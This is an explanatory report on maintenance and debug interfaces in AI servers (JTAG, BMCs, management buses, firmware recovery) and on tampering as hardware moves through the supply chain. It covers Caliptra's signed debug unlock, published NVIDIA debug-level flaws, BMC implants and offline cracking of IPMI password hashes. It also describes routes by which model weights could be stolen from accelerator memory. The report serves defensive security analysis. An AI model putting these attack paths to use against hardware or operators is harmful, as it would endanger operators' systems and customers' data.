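# Maintenance Interfaces on AI Hardware and Tampering in Transit

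## What an AI server contains and who handles it

Maintenance interfaces are the ports, buses, controllers and command sets that engineers use to test, diagnose, repair and update computer hardware outside its normal operation. AI servers, the machines on which companies train and run large AI models, have many of them. Some give extensive control to anyone who connects, and vendors often withhold the specifications or keys. Tampering in transit means altering a machine or one of its parts after one trusted party has sent it and before the next has accepted it. This is a separate risk, but the two overlap because a tamperer may well use the same connectors and small management computers as repair technicians.

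### Inside the server

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google, Amazon and others design their own kinds. Data centres pack accelerators densely, often eight to a server. The DGX B300 from NVIDIA, the largest designer of these chips, is a useful example because the company publishes its parts list. It belongs to the Blackwell Ultra generation. NVIDIA has since moved on to Rubin GPUs but kept the eight-GPU layout.

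The machine weighs 168 kg with its power supplies, so few people could carry it away unnoticed. The parts inside are easier to reach because most sit on two trays that slide out on rails for servicing, and technicians can replace some of them on site.

The GPU tray holds the server's eight GPUs, each with 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, for a total of about 2.3 TB. This memory consists of chips stacked inside the same package as the processor. Two switch chips pass data between the GPUs fast enough for all eight to work on one model together. The tray also holds eight network cards, which link the server to others in the cluster, and the HGX management controller (HMC), a small computer that manages the GPU board separately from the rest of the server. HGX is NVIDIA's eight-GPU platform, which other companies build into their own servers.

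The motherboard tray is closer to an ordinary server. Two Intel processors (the "host") run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Two more network cards, with their own processors, carry storage and management traffic. The tray has ten solid-state drives. The eight that store data encrypt themselves, and the two that hold the operating system can be encrypted in software.

This side of the machine also has the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small always-on computer that controls power, firmware and console independently of the main system. In the B300 it sits on a replaceable module and has its own network port, which gives an administrator a remote keyboard, screen and storage. The BMC still runs when fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, although the server will not start. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the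 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that a BMC can change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the server boots, and that researchers have found a range of flaws in these controllers. One server can contain several BMCs. In the clusters that NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* covers, the BlueField network cards have them too.

NVIDIA's other main design is the rack-scale system, in which many thin trays work as one large machine. The parts are much the same. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists four GPUs, two host processors, a BMC and a security chip for each tray.

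### Firmware and the checks on it

Nearly all these parts run firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. It is usually stored in a flash memory chip, which keeps its contents without power. The August 2026 release in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries for this server, including the BMC, the HMC, the GPUs, the power supplies, the drives and several small programmable logic chips. Broadcom, Intel, Delta and Micron make some of the parts, so an operator who relies on the machine's firmware relies on those companies as well as NVIDIA. The release fixed security problems in the GPU tray, and the previous release was numbered 26.07.1, which suggests updates about once a month. Owners therefore need a way to update firmware and cannot simply seal the machine shut.

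Digital signatures are the main safeguard on that route. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature from the firmware file. A device with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since.

Secure boot applies this check every time a device starts, with each piece of start-up code verifying the signature on the next before running it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study of hardware-backed guarantees about AI development, also describe rollback protection, which makes a device reject versions older than a minimum version number stored in its secure memory. Without it, an attacker could reinstall an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne warn that on poorly protected devices, physical interference can make the secure boot check pass when it should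 fail. Signed firmware also passes the check if it contains an accidental mistake.

The chain of checks starts from a root of trust, a hardware component that is assumed to behave correctly and that typically also guards the cryptographic keys. The B300's firmware list includes external roots of trust (chips separate from the ones they check) for the BMC, the host's start-up firmware and the GPU tray, along with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip.

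Attestation is a device's signed report of its identity and of the firmware and settings it started with. Secure boot works inside the machine, while attestation lets someone elsewhere check whether the machine started with what it should have. The report can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secret.

Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep data private from the machine's operator during processing. Ordinary encryption protects data on a drive or cable, but a processor has to decrypt data to compute on it. Confidential computing confines decryption and computation to an isolated area of the hardware, and a customer can ask for attestation before sending anything there.

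### From the chip plant to the scrap dealer

NVIDIA designs its chips and other companies make them. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report*, TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Workers at the chip plant handle bare wafers. The packaging plant joins processor and memory into one unit, which makes the wiring between them hard to reach. Even the Blackwell chips that TSMC makes in Arizona cross the Pacific for this step, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. Workers then mount the finished packages on boards. This work has begun to move to the United States, and Wistron now makes one type of NVIDIA processor board in Texas, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*.

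Server makers number the stages of assembly. GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels* explains a scheme in which level 6 is a chassis with motherboard, power supply and cooling, level 10 is a complete server, level 11 is a full rack and level 12 is a cluster of racks, though the exact scope varies between manufacturers. Level 10 matters most here because workers at that stage install the processors, accelerators, memory and network cards. They may also load firmware for the BMC and other parts, then test the result, including the firmware versions. Technicians match firmware versions across the rack at level 11 and across the cluster at level 12, so authorized workers may change a machine's firmware three times before it reaches its owner.

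People early on this route have the deepest access to the hardware but rarely know where a particular chip is going. From level 10 onwards, the work follows a customer's order, so someone who wanted to alter only one buyer's machines would probably try to do so at that level or later.

The parts of an AI server travel a long way before they reach a data centre. Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology* shows that the Taiwanese server builder makes boards and chassis in Tainan in Taiwan and Johor Bahru in Malaysia, then ships them by air or sea to Mexico, Czechia or Johor Bahru for assembly into servers and racks. Some key components go straight from their makers to the assembly site. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) reports that Mexico imported US$28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with US$15.1 billion in all of 2025. Mexico exported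 US$82.9 billion of servers in the same six months, and nearly 94% of such exports go to the United States. A chip made in Phoenix can therefore reach a data centre in Texas by way of Taiwan and Mexico.

Carriers, freight agents and customs officers have custody along the way, usually of a closed crate, though freight companies sometimes open it. AI servers need specialised handling and "assembly-adjacent services", according to The Loadstar's *Advance booking critical as hi-tech nabs peak airfreight capacity*, and DHL (2026) offers to pre-configure racks in its North American warehouses. Governments can also add a stop. In February 2026 the US government licensed the sale of small numbers of NVIDIA's H200 accelerators to certain Chinese customers, and the licence requires an inspection in the United States before delivery. NVIDIA had earned nothing under the licence by the time of the *2026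 Annual Report*.

Vendor staff are often present when the hardware arrives. NVIDIA's service staff, for example, lead the installation and first start-up of its large DGX clusters. The customer owns the hardware, but NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* allows for housing it in a commercial data centre, where the landlord's guards and technicians work around the customer's machines.

People continue to have physical access to AI hardware after installation because it often breaks. Guo and Tomlinson describe failures at the largest sites as daily and sometimes hourly. For each failure, a technician may visit the rack, a depot may send a spare, and the faulty part may go back to a repair shop. DHL (2026) keeps parts at more than 150 places in the United States and Canada for delivery within four hours. It stocks cooling and power equipment, not accelerators, but the pressure to restore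 service is the same for both, and an urgent spare probably gets a briefer inspection than a delivery of new racks.

Records of who has handled a server are least complete at the end of its life. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Owners may then move machines to lighter work, sell them, return them to a leasing company or scrap them. Resellers and recyclers receive any data the owner did not erase, and a second-hand buyer may be unable to trace the machine's earlier handlers.

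### What an attacker could want

The obvious target for a thief is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. They are held in accelerator memory while the model runs. At one byte per weight, the B300's 2.3 TB can hold more than two trillion weights, so a thief might need to compromise only one server to copy a whole model. Training data and customers' prompts pass through the same memory. RAND, a US research organisation, defines five security levels for weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states.

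An attacker might prefer to corrupt the computation. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which a memory-disturbance attack on GPUs badly reduced a model's accuracy. They also describe silent data corruption, in which defective chips that passed factory tests return wrong results without any error message. Operators therefore already expect some wrong results and may blame deliberate corruption on a faulty chip.

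Disabling machines is a cruder attack. An article by the security vendor Rambus in Semiconductor Engineering lists tampering with accelerators to deny their use among the threats, and Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. But operators plan for failures by saving progress regularly, and they can recompute only the part of a step that was lost. An attacker who disabled a few machines would cause little more disruption than ordinary failures do. Lasting harm would require disabling many machines at once or causing a fault that came back after every repair.

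Lasting access serves all these aims. Firmware starts before the operating system and runs with high privileges. An implant there survives the usual remedy for a compromised computer, which is to reinstall the system or replace the drives. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centres face. They also warn that states and others target hardware on its way through the supply chain to install backdoors, steal designs or enable sabotage, though they name actual incidents only for software supply chains.

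### Three kinds of access

Whether any of this is feasible depends on how the attacker reaches the machine.

Network access means reaching the server from another computer. The most sensitive target is the BMC, which operators normally put on a management network separate from the AI workload's traffic. With the BMC's address, a user name and a password, an administrator can install firmware without touching the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* describes how to update many servers from one list. An intruder with the same credentials could do the same on every machine that accepts them.

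Host access means running software on the server's own processors. Administrators have it, and so do customers who rent computing time, to varying degrees. A customer who rents a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares the hardware with others, can use only part of the server, while one who rents the whole machine may control its operating system. Operators can also update the B300's firmware from the host. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents working inside a data centre among its insiders, and the access these agents have is mostly host access.

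Physical access means having the hardware in hand, as factory workers, freight handlers, repair technicians and scrap dealers do at different times. They can open the case, swap a module, read or rewrite a flash chip, or attach equipment to connectors that no network reaches. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop them. They are limited by time, skill and the need to reach each machine individually, unless they work at a point in the factory that every unit passes through.

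An attacker can use one kind of access to gain another. Guo and Tomlinson observe that an attacker can plant code in a server's start-up firmware after breaking into its BMC or renting the whole machine. Someone with a few minutes of physical access might install an implant that can be reached over the network for years. The reverse is harder, because an intruder on the network cannot solder a new component onto a board.

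## Maintenance interfaces and debug access levels

### What the term covers

A maintenance interface is a port or command set that its maker provided for upkeep rather than for the machine's normal work, which for an AI server is training and running models. A debug port is still a maintenance interface when a thief connects to it, because the definition depends on the interface's intended purpose.

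Ordinary data ports, such as network cards, the links between GPUs, and PCI Express (PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processors and its accelerators), carry the workload. The same connection can also carry maintenance commands. For example, a GPU receives training data over PCIe and may receive new firmware the same way. In that case the maintenance interface is the set of update commands, not PCIe itself. An operator cannot close the update path by disconnecting PCIe, because the GPU would stop working, so the device itself has to reject the commands.

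A user's administration tool, such as a job scheduler or a command line, works through the operating system and has only the powers the operating system grants. A maintenance interface works underneath or beside the operating system. A BMC can replace a server's start-up firmware while the operating system is shut down, so the operating system can't prevent or log the change. Some programs do both administration and maintenance. NVIDIA's command-line GPU utility mostly reports temperature and load, which is administration, but it can also reset a GPU that has stopped responding, which is maintenance.

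### The main kinds

| Kind | Ordinary use | What it can reach | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip test and debug port (JTAG) | Factory tests and failure analysis | Processor registers and memory; with scan testing on, almost every storage cell in the chip | Contact with the test pins, or control of a board controller that connects to them |
| Serial console | Watching a machine start, and repairing one that will not | Start-up messages, sometimes a boot menu or command line | A cable to the board, or a BMC login where the BMC relays the console |
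| Management bus (I2C, SMBus, I3C) | Readings of temperature and power, inventory, firmware delivery | Sensors, voltage regulators, small memory chips, the management functions of other parts | Control of a part on the bus, or contact with its wires |
| Firmware update or recovery mode | Fixing flaws, and reviving a device whose firmware has failed | The code that the device will run from its next start | Administrator rights on the host or BMC; for some recovery modes, physical access |
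| Vendor diagnostic software | Stress tests and fault reports | Whatever commands the device's firmware accepts, documented or not | Administrator rights on the host and a copy of the vendor's tool |

The Joint Test Action Group designed JTAG in the 1980s so that factories could check the solder joints on crowded circuit boards. A tester connected to a handful of pins can set a value on one chip's output and check whether it arrives at the next chip. Chipmakers later added debugging functions to the same pins, so an engineer can now use them to halt a processor, step through its code and read its memory. Scan testing reaches deeper into the chip. The maker links the chip's storage cells into long chains, so that a test machine can load a pattern, run the chip for an instant and shift the result out. Anyone who can operate those chains can also shift out whatever the cells held before, including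 any encryption keys.

Using JTAG usually requires physical access to the board. On some boards, though, a controller connects to the test pins to start or diagnose the chip, and an intruder who takes over that controller gets JTAG access without entering the building.

A serial console is a text connection to a device and the easiest way to find out why a machine will not start. The risk it poses depends on how much access the manufacturer left enabled, which ranges from only printing a log to providing a command prompt with full privileges.

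The management buses are two-wire connections that run across a server board. I2C is the original, SMBus is a stricter version of it, and I3C is the faster successor. I2C has no built-in way to establish which part is sending a message, so one compromised part can interfere with other parts on the bus. Many servers use the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) over these buses and PCIe. MCTP is a common message format that lets a BMC communicate with a GPU and a network card in the same way.

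These buses used to carry little more than temperature readings, but they now also deliver code. One example is Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own chips. In version 2.0 of the specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware consortium that maintains it, the BMC or a similar part can send a chip its firmware over I3C every time the chip starts, and the chip then fetches the remaining pieces through MCTP. Such a chip needs no flash memory of its own for firmware, which removes one place to hide an implant. However, the BMC then supplies everything the chip runs, and only signature checks prevent a compromised BMC from loading malicious code onto the chip.

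Recovery modes need separate attention from ordinary updates because the firmware that would normally check new code has failed, leaving only the device's built-in functions to check it. A careless maker could skip this check, since the priority is to get the device running. For both recovery and normal starts, Caliptra uses read-only code inside the chip to verify the signature on the first image before running it.

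Vendor diagnostic software is the least visible kind of maintenance interface because it is just a program and a set of commands, with no connector of its own. Vendors often give it only to repair partners, and people disagree about whether that secrecy protects anyone.

### Why chips have debug ports

A large accelerator has tens or hundreds of billions of transistors, and some of the chips on every wafer are defective. The maker uses scan testing to find the defective chips before the packaging plant joins them to expensive memory. Engineers also need to see inside the first samples of a new design, since simulation does not catch every mistake.

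Engineers need debug access again when chips fail in service. Finding the cause of silent data corruption, for instance, may require stopping the chip mid-calculation and reading its internal state. If the cause is a design flaw, every operator of that chip model benefits from knowing it.

Hardly anyone needs this access for the rest of a chip's life, but the test circuits are part of the silicon, so the maker has to switch them off. Leaving the test pins unconnected on the board offers little protection, because anyone who has the board can connect them. If software switches the port off at each startup, the port stays open until that software runs. The stronger method is to permanently record inside the chip that the port is disabled.

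### Life cycle states and fuses

Chipmakers control test and debug access with one-time fuses, tiny elements on the chip that a programming pulse permanently changes. A fuse typically reads as 0 before the pulse and 1 after it. A group of fuses can record the chip's life cycle state. At each start, a hardware circuit reads the recorded state and enables only the test and debug functions allowed in that state.

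CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) documents such a scheme in full. It adapts the life cycle controller of OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. The main states are these:

| State | Purpose | Test and debug functions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip, as it comes off the wafer | Off |
| Test locked | Protecting chips between manufacturing sites | Off |
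| Test unlocked | Factory testing | All on |
| Manufacturing | Installing the chip's secrets | Debug on, scan testing off |
| Production | Service in the field | Off, unless someone presents a valid signed request |
| Production end | Service in the field, with no later move to the repair state | Off, unless someone presents a valid signed request |
| Return (RMA) | Analysis of a faulty chip | All on |
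| Scrap | End of life | Off, and the chip no longer runs |

RMA stands for return merchandise authorization, the paperwork for sending back faulty goods. Chips move through the states in one direction, except that they can alternate between locked and unlocked test states in the factory. Once a chip reaches production, it can never go back to manufacturing. Most state changes require a token, a secret value that the chip compares with one already fixed inside it. Moving from production to the RMA state also requires a signal on a physical pin, so someone who has stolen the token still needs physical access to the chip.

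OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes the locked test states as a way for the chip's creator to protect devices in transit. OpenTitan uses the matching tokens to disable chips while they travel from one manufacturing stage to the next, so a thief who takes a crate of locked chips cannot test or program them. The protection is weaker for raw chips, because one token unlocks every blank chip of a design and a single leak exposes them all. This matters less than it seems to, since a raw chip does not yet contain any secrets, but an intruder could be the first to write to it.

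A chip whose fuses match none of the listed states counts as invalid, and its hardware blocks all functions and any change to another state. This happens whether the fuses have worn out or someone has tampered with them.

A maker who wants certainty can disable debug access permanently, which leaves no key to steal and no procedure for an impostor to imitate. However, nobody can then examine a failed chip without cutting it open. Authenticated reopening keeps diagnosis possible, but security then depends on whoever holds the keys. Caliptra's production-end state disables access only partly. It permanently rules out the return state, which allows unrestricted scan testing, but still accepts signed requests for limited debugging.

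### An authenticated unlock

A debug access level sets how much of a chip a connected diagnostic tool may read or change. In Caliptra, a chip in production has up to eight such levels, all closed. CHIPS Alliance specifies a sequence for opening one.

1. A pin on the chip signals that someone intends to debug it. The signal has to be present before the security block comes out of reset, so software alone cannot begin the process.
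2. The hardware erases its working copies of the chip's secrets, including the unique value from which the chip derives its identity.
3. The diagnostic equipment asks for a particular level.
4. The chip sends back its 32-byte identifier and a 48-byte random number, the challenge.
5. The key holder, normally the vendor, signs this message with the private keys for the level. The equipment returns the signatures along with the matching public keys.
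6. The chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public keys and compares it with the fingerprint in its fuses for that level. If they match, it uses the keys to check the signatures.
7. If the signatures are valid, the chip signals the granted level to its other circuits, which open the functions that belong to it.

The random challenge prevents replay. Without it, anyone who recorded one session by tapping the wires at a repair depot could reuse the correct response to open the chip at any later time. Because the chip draws a new 384-bit number for each session, an old signature does not work.

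The identifier ties the permission to one chip. Suppose an attacker sends the challenge from a stolen accelerator to the vendor's signing service and claims that it came from a board awaiting repair. The service cannot tell from the random number which chip produced it, but it can check the identifier in the signed message against the repair records and refuse the request. An approved signature also will not unlock a different chip, even if a faulty random number generator makes both chips issue the same challenge.

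The fingerprint in the fuses stops an attacker from signing the challenge with a key pair they generated themselves. The signature would be mathematically valid, but the public key would not match the fingerprint. The fuses store fingerprints instead of the keys to save space, since fuses are large for the amount of data they hold. The two public keys for one level take up 2,688 bytes, while their fingerprint takes 48. The scheme relies on the manufacturer's start-up code to copy the fingerprints from the fuses into registers before the check.

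Another advantage is that the chip stores nothing that would help an attacker forge a signature. A chip that checked a shared password would hold a copy or hash of it, and if the maker used one password for a whole product line, a single leak would give access to every unit. Caliptra does use a simple secret token for debugging in the manufacturing state, which CHIPS Alliance justifies on the grounds that the chip is still in an authorised facility at that stage.

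One of the two signatures is based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The other uses ML-DSA, a newer standard designed to withstand such an attack.

According to CHIPS Alliance, a chip can go from unlocked to locked only through a cold boot, in which it loses power completely. If a technician forgets to end a debug session, the chip stays unlocked until the next cold boot. The chip erases its working copies of secrets when the session starts, and it reads the originals from the fuses again only after a cold boot in the locked state. A cold boot does not undo changes that someone made elsewhere during the session, for example to a flash chip on the same board. Secure boot and attestation have to detect those changes.

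Attestation also covers debug sessions. Caliptra mixes the chip's debug status into the calculation that produces its signing keys, and it marks an unlocked chip's certificate as in debug mode. A customer who checks the certificate before sending data can see that the chip is unlocked. An unlocked chip also derives different keys, so it cannot produce the signatures it would make when locked.

These protections have limits. If a vendor fuses the same key fingerprints into every chip of a model, anyone who obtains the private keys can produce valid signatures and unlock any of those chips they can physically reach. Attackers can also use fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's voltage or clock at a chosen moment so that it misreads a value or skips an instruction. CHIPS Alliance lists the debug and security settings among the targets of such attacks, but it only recommends countermeasures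 and leaves chipmakers to build them. Its threat model excludes attacks that involve cutting into the chip's package.

Caliptra clears only its own keys and signals to the surrounding chip that debugging is about to start. Whether an accelerator then clears the model weights in its memory depends on what its designer connected to that signal.

The lowest debug level opens Caliptra itself, and CHIPS Alliance leaves each chipmaker to define the higher ones. The AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA engineers who contributed to Caliptra made the locking mechanism public, and the specification lists Google and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products as committed users. However, the specification doesn't define what the fifth level, for example, allows on a particular chip.

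### When a part has the wrong level

Each register and memory area behind a debug port needs an access level, and a designer can get one wrong while everything else works. *CWE-1244* covers this mistake in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, run by the US non-profit MITRE. The entry applies to products whose debug interface has several access levels but which assign the wrong one to something inside the chip, so that an untrusted tool can reach it. A separate entry, CWE-1191, covers debug interfaces that lack authorization altogether.

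In one of the catalogue's two worked examples, a chip's control bit for disabling JTAG is off at power-up, and software turns it on only after the chip has started. During that short interval, someone with JTAG access can change the start-up process and then read everything in the processor, including encryption keys. The remedy is to disable JTAG by default.

The other example comes from a processor with planted bugs that was used in a hardware hacking contest. It was supposed to grant debug access only if the privilege level was sufficient and the password was correct. Each check worked, but the code combined their results with "or" instead of "and", so passing either one was enough. Testing the checks separately would not have revealed the flaw, and changing that one operator fixed it.

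MITRE rates only one remedy as highly effective, which is letting only trusted parties use debug interfaces that reach sensitive material. It rates shielding and tamper resistance as limited in effectiveness. It also suggests that buyers and auditors compare two devices, and says the design needs changing if their debug passcodes are missing or identical. Caliptra's signed unlock would pass this test because no two chips accept the same response.

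GCVE's *CWE-1244*, a listing from a European vulnerability database, has 23 published flaws in this class, including a high-severity one in the HGX management controller. This is probably an undercount, since finding such a flaw usually takes the chip's design files or a lot of probing.

One of the 23, CVE-2025-23302, affects the LS10, a chip inside NVIDIA's AI servers. NVIDIA published the vulnerability on 4 September 2025. It sells the LS10 as an NVSwitch, the type of chip that passes data between GPUs, and each one in the rack-mounted version has 64 of the fast GPU links. According to the two-sentence official description in NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025), a misconfiguration of the LS10 could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level, which might lead to denial of service.

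GCVE's *CVE-2025-23302* (2025) lists a medium severity score of 4.2 out of 10. NVIDIA assigned the score, and NIST has not added its own. According to NVIDIA, an attacker needs local access and some existing privileges, and the attack is difficult to carry out. NVIDIA rates the effect on integrity and availability as low, with no effect on confidentiality. The flaw affects Hopper systems up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell systems up to 1.2.0. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation when it reviewed the flaw on the day of publication. In November 2026, a statistical model that forecasts attacks estimated about a 0.13% chance of exploitation in the following month, lower than for 97% of known flaws.

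A second flaw from the same day is described in the same words and has the same score. *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, places it in the VBIOS, the firmware that starts a GPU.

The two flaws suggest that some debug settings are within reach of a customer who rents a whole server. "Local access" in this scoring system normally means running software on the machine, so an attacker may be able to change a debug level from the host without touching a test pin. Outsiders also have little means of checking NVIDIA's rating. A switch chip carries the intermediate results that GPUs exchange while they run a model, so debug access to it could in principle expose data. NVIDIA's rating implies that this particular level does not, but only someone who knows what access the level gives could confirm that. Neither flaw is evidence that anyone can steal weights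 through a debug setting.

### A board that needs its JTAG link

Caliptra can shut the debug port in the field because a chip does not need it to run. Graphcore, a British designer of AI accelerators, had a harder problem. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental form of confidential computing that Microsoft and Graphcore researchers built into one of the company's accelerators, called intelligence processing units (IPUs). The addition took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by less than 5%.

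The development board holds two IPUs, a microcontroller that starts them and manages their power, and a separate security chip that acts as the root of trust. The microcontroller reaches the IPUs through JTAG, and the security chip communicates with them through the microcontroller. The board therefore relies on a maintenance interface for both everyday operation and security, and blowing a fuse to disable that interface would disable the board.

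The design is meant to keep a customer's code and data encrypted everywhere outside the IPU. Vaswani and colleagues therefore treat the IPU's internal memory as reachable only over private channels on the chip. That rule has to apply to JTAG as well as to the host, or the microcontroller could read unencrypted the same data that is encrypted over PCIe. The JTAG port stays in use but is blocked from that memory.

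The two controllers are vulnerable when firmware is first loaded into them. A blank controller has no earlier code that could check the firmware, so whoever loads it can choose what the controller runs. Vaswani and colleagues assume that attackers control manufacturing and assembly from the moment the finished design goes to the chip plant, including the steps that load firmware and secrets. Their design therefore includes protocols for loading firmware in a hostile factory.

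CHIPS Alliance justifies using a simple token in the factory by assuming the opposite, that the facility is trustworthy. That may be fair for the chip plant, but Graphcore's assumption looks safer once a chip goes on to board makers and server builders in several countries. Caliptra does give buyers some protection. When a new chip arrives, its owner can write random values into spare fuses, and the chip then derives from them an additional identity that someone who copied the factory secrets earlier cannot reproduce.

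The Graphcore prototype's root of trust is a separate chip, a weakness that Caliptra was designed to avoid. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that a physical attacker could interfere with the link between that chip and the IPUs. CHIPS Alliance says more generally that a person of reasonable skill can get around a separate root of trust by inserting a device on its connections. Both groups recommend moving the root of trust inside the processor. Vaswani and colleagues put it outside only because of constraints on the prototype.

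### A faulty board goes back to the vendor

Whether a connection is a maintenance interface depends on what the maker provided it for, so sending a board for repair doesn't change which of its connections qualify. Suppose a GPU board starts returning wrong results, and the operator sends it to the vendor, whose engineers want to look inside the chip. On the test bench, every connection serves diagnosis, including PCIe. PCIe is still a data port there, as it was in the rack, though the diagnostic commands that travel over it are a maintenance interface. The debug port is a maintenance interface in both places. Once the board leaves the operator's building, however, a completely different group of people can reach these interfaces.

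A vendor using Caliptra would have two ways to open the chip. The first, the signed unlock, gives limited access and ends with a cold boot, after which the chip could return to service. But it runs as code on the chip's own security processor, which has to start, produce a random number and verify two signatures, and a badly damaged chip may be unable to do that. The second, moving the chip to the return state, enables every test function. Hardware circuits carry out the move without any firmware, so it is more likely to work on a broken chip. The move is permanent, however, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* no longer counts such a chip as part of the active fleet.

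An operator can make it a rule that refurbished parts never include chips that have been in the return state. The operator can enforce this because Caliptra treats the return state as a form of debug mode, which is recorded in the chip's certificate. It is harder to set a rule for chips that the vendor opened with a signed unlock, because after a cold boot their certificates look the same as they did before the unlock. For those chips, the operator has to rely on the vendor's account of the repair and on its own checks afterward.

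A board sent back for repair still holds the random values that the owner wrote into its fuses when it first arrived. CHIPS Alliance warns that these values do not protect against someone who reads the fuses later, and gives returns for repair as an example. If the vendor sends the same board back, its old identity no longer proves that nobody has copied it. The owner can write new values if any spare fuses remain, but there are only a few.

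Customer data is a smaller worry, but a reset may not erase it. According to Vaswani and colleagues, neither of the two main kinds of reset on Graphcore's accelerator clears the chip's memory. Removing power does, because the memory loses its contents without it, as does the high-bandwidth memory on a GPU. Flash chips on the board keep their contents without power, so logs and settings go to the depot unless the operator erases them first, which may be impossible if the board no longer starts.

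An operator with very sensitive workloads may decide that no faulty board leaves the site. It can destroy the board instead, but it then loses the warranty replacement and the vendor loses the evidence about the fault. If its chips use Caliptra, the operator can also move them to the production-end state before putting them into service. The vendor could still open such a chip for limited debugging with a signed request, but a stolen token could not unlock its full test functions.

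## Management controllers and the evidence on their security

Administrators need a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) every day, often from another building, so it has a network address and a login. Because of this daily use, an operator cannot close it before the server goes into service, as a chipmaker can with a chip's debug port. Outsiders have examined BMCs more closely than most other maintenance interfaces.

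### A second computer in the server

A BMC has its own processor, memory and flash chip, and it usually runs Linux. It starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, and it keeps running when the host is off. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, HD Moore, head of the network-discovery company runZero, explained that only cutting the mains power stops it. Engineers call access through a BMC out-of-band management because it bypasses the host's operating system and, ideally, its network.

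The BMC has its own network port on some boards and shares one with the host's network card on others, so that one cable carries both kinds of traffic. Whoever wrote the firewall rules for that cable probably considered only the server. Many boards support both arrangements, and a single command to the BMC switches between them. The command takes administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, but Moore found that a lesser operator account is enough on Huawei's. A network diagram that shows the BMC on a separate network can therefore become wrong without any change to the cabling.

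A BMC login gives control of the server's power switch and text console, as well as the remote keyboard, screen and storage, and lets its holder start the server from their own disk image. For the DGX B300, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* also lists control of user accounts, start-up settings and boot order. Redfish is the current web-based standard for managing servers. The older Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) dates from 1998 and still runs on many machines. On the B300, an IPMI account with enough privileges also works for Redfish, so a password for such an account that leaks through IPMI also gives access to Redfish.

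Like other firmware implants, an implant in the BMC survives reinstallation of the host, because the controller's firmware, settings and accounts are stored on its own flash chip. An administrator can order a firmware upgrade, but the BMC itself usually installs it and reports the result. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers in 2021, faked the upgrade and stayed in place. It could also wipe the host's drives on command. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, warns in *BMC&C* (2023) that removing such an implant can require special tools or even soldering.

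An intruder can also move from the host to the BMC. A channel inside the server connects the two, and on many machines it requires no login. Moore found that OpenBMC, open-source firmware that many manufacturers build on, gives administrator rights to every command that arrives through this channel. A host administrator can therefore create a BMC account without knowing a BMC password. This helps an owner who has lost the password, but it is a problem for companies that rent out whole servers, because their customers are host administrators.

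### The hash that IPMI gives away

The security researcher Dan Farmer publicised IPMI's best-known weakness in 2013. During login, the caller and the BMC must each prove that they have the account's password without sending it, and the BMC does so first. It sends a keyed hash computed from the password and values the caller already has. A caller without the password can stop there and hash one guess after another in the same way until a result matches. The guessing happens on the attacker's own machines, so the BMC records no failed logins and never locks the account.

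This flaw, CVE-2013-4786, has no patch because version 2.0 of the IPMI standard requires the reply. A well-designed system stores only a one-way hash of each password, but the standard forces a BMC to store every IPMI password in a recoverable form because the BMC needs the password itself to compute its proof.

The harm from a leaked hash depends on how hard the password is to guess. Supermicro, whose machines are common in GPU data centres, gives each new server a random password of ten capital letters, printed on a label. There are 26^10, or about 141 trillion, such passwords. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), the security firm Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour, or roughly 39 billion guesses a second. At that speed, trying every sixteen-character password made of digits and upper- and lower-case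 letters (62^16 possibilities) would take tens of billions of years.

Lava tested the ten-letter case on two servers at a US company that rents out GPU machines and permits such research. It recovered both factory passwords and went no further, and the company closed the exposure. Supermicro accepted that the attack was plausible and said it would review its default passwords for future hardware. It already advises customers to change the password during setup.

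### NVIDIA's study of the firmware in its own servers

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own attack team examined a BMC running MegaRAC, firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to many server makers. Without the source code, the team reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. The team first presented the work in August 2023, in a talk that DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023) summarises.

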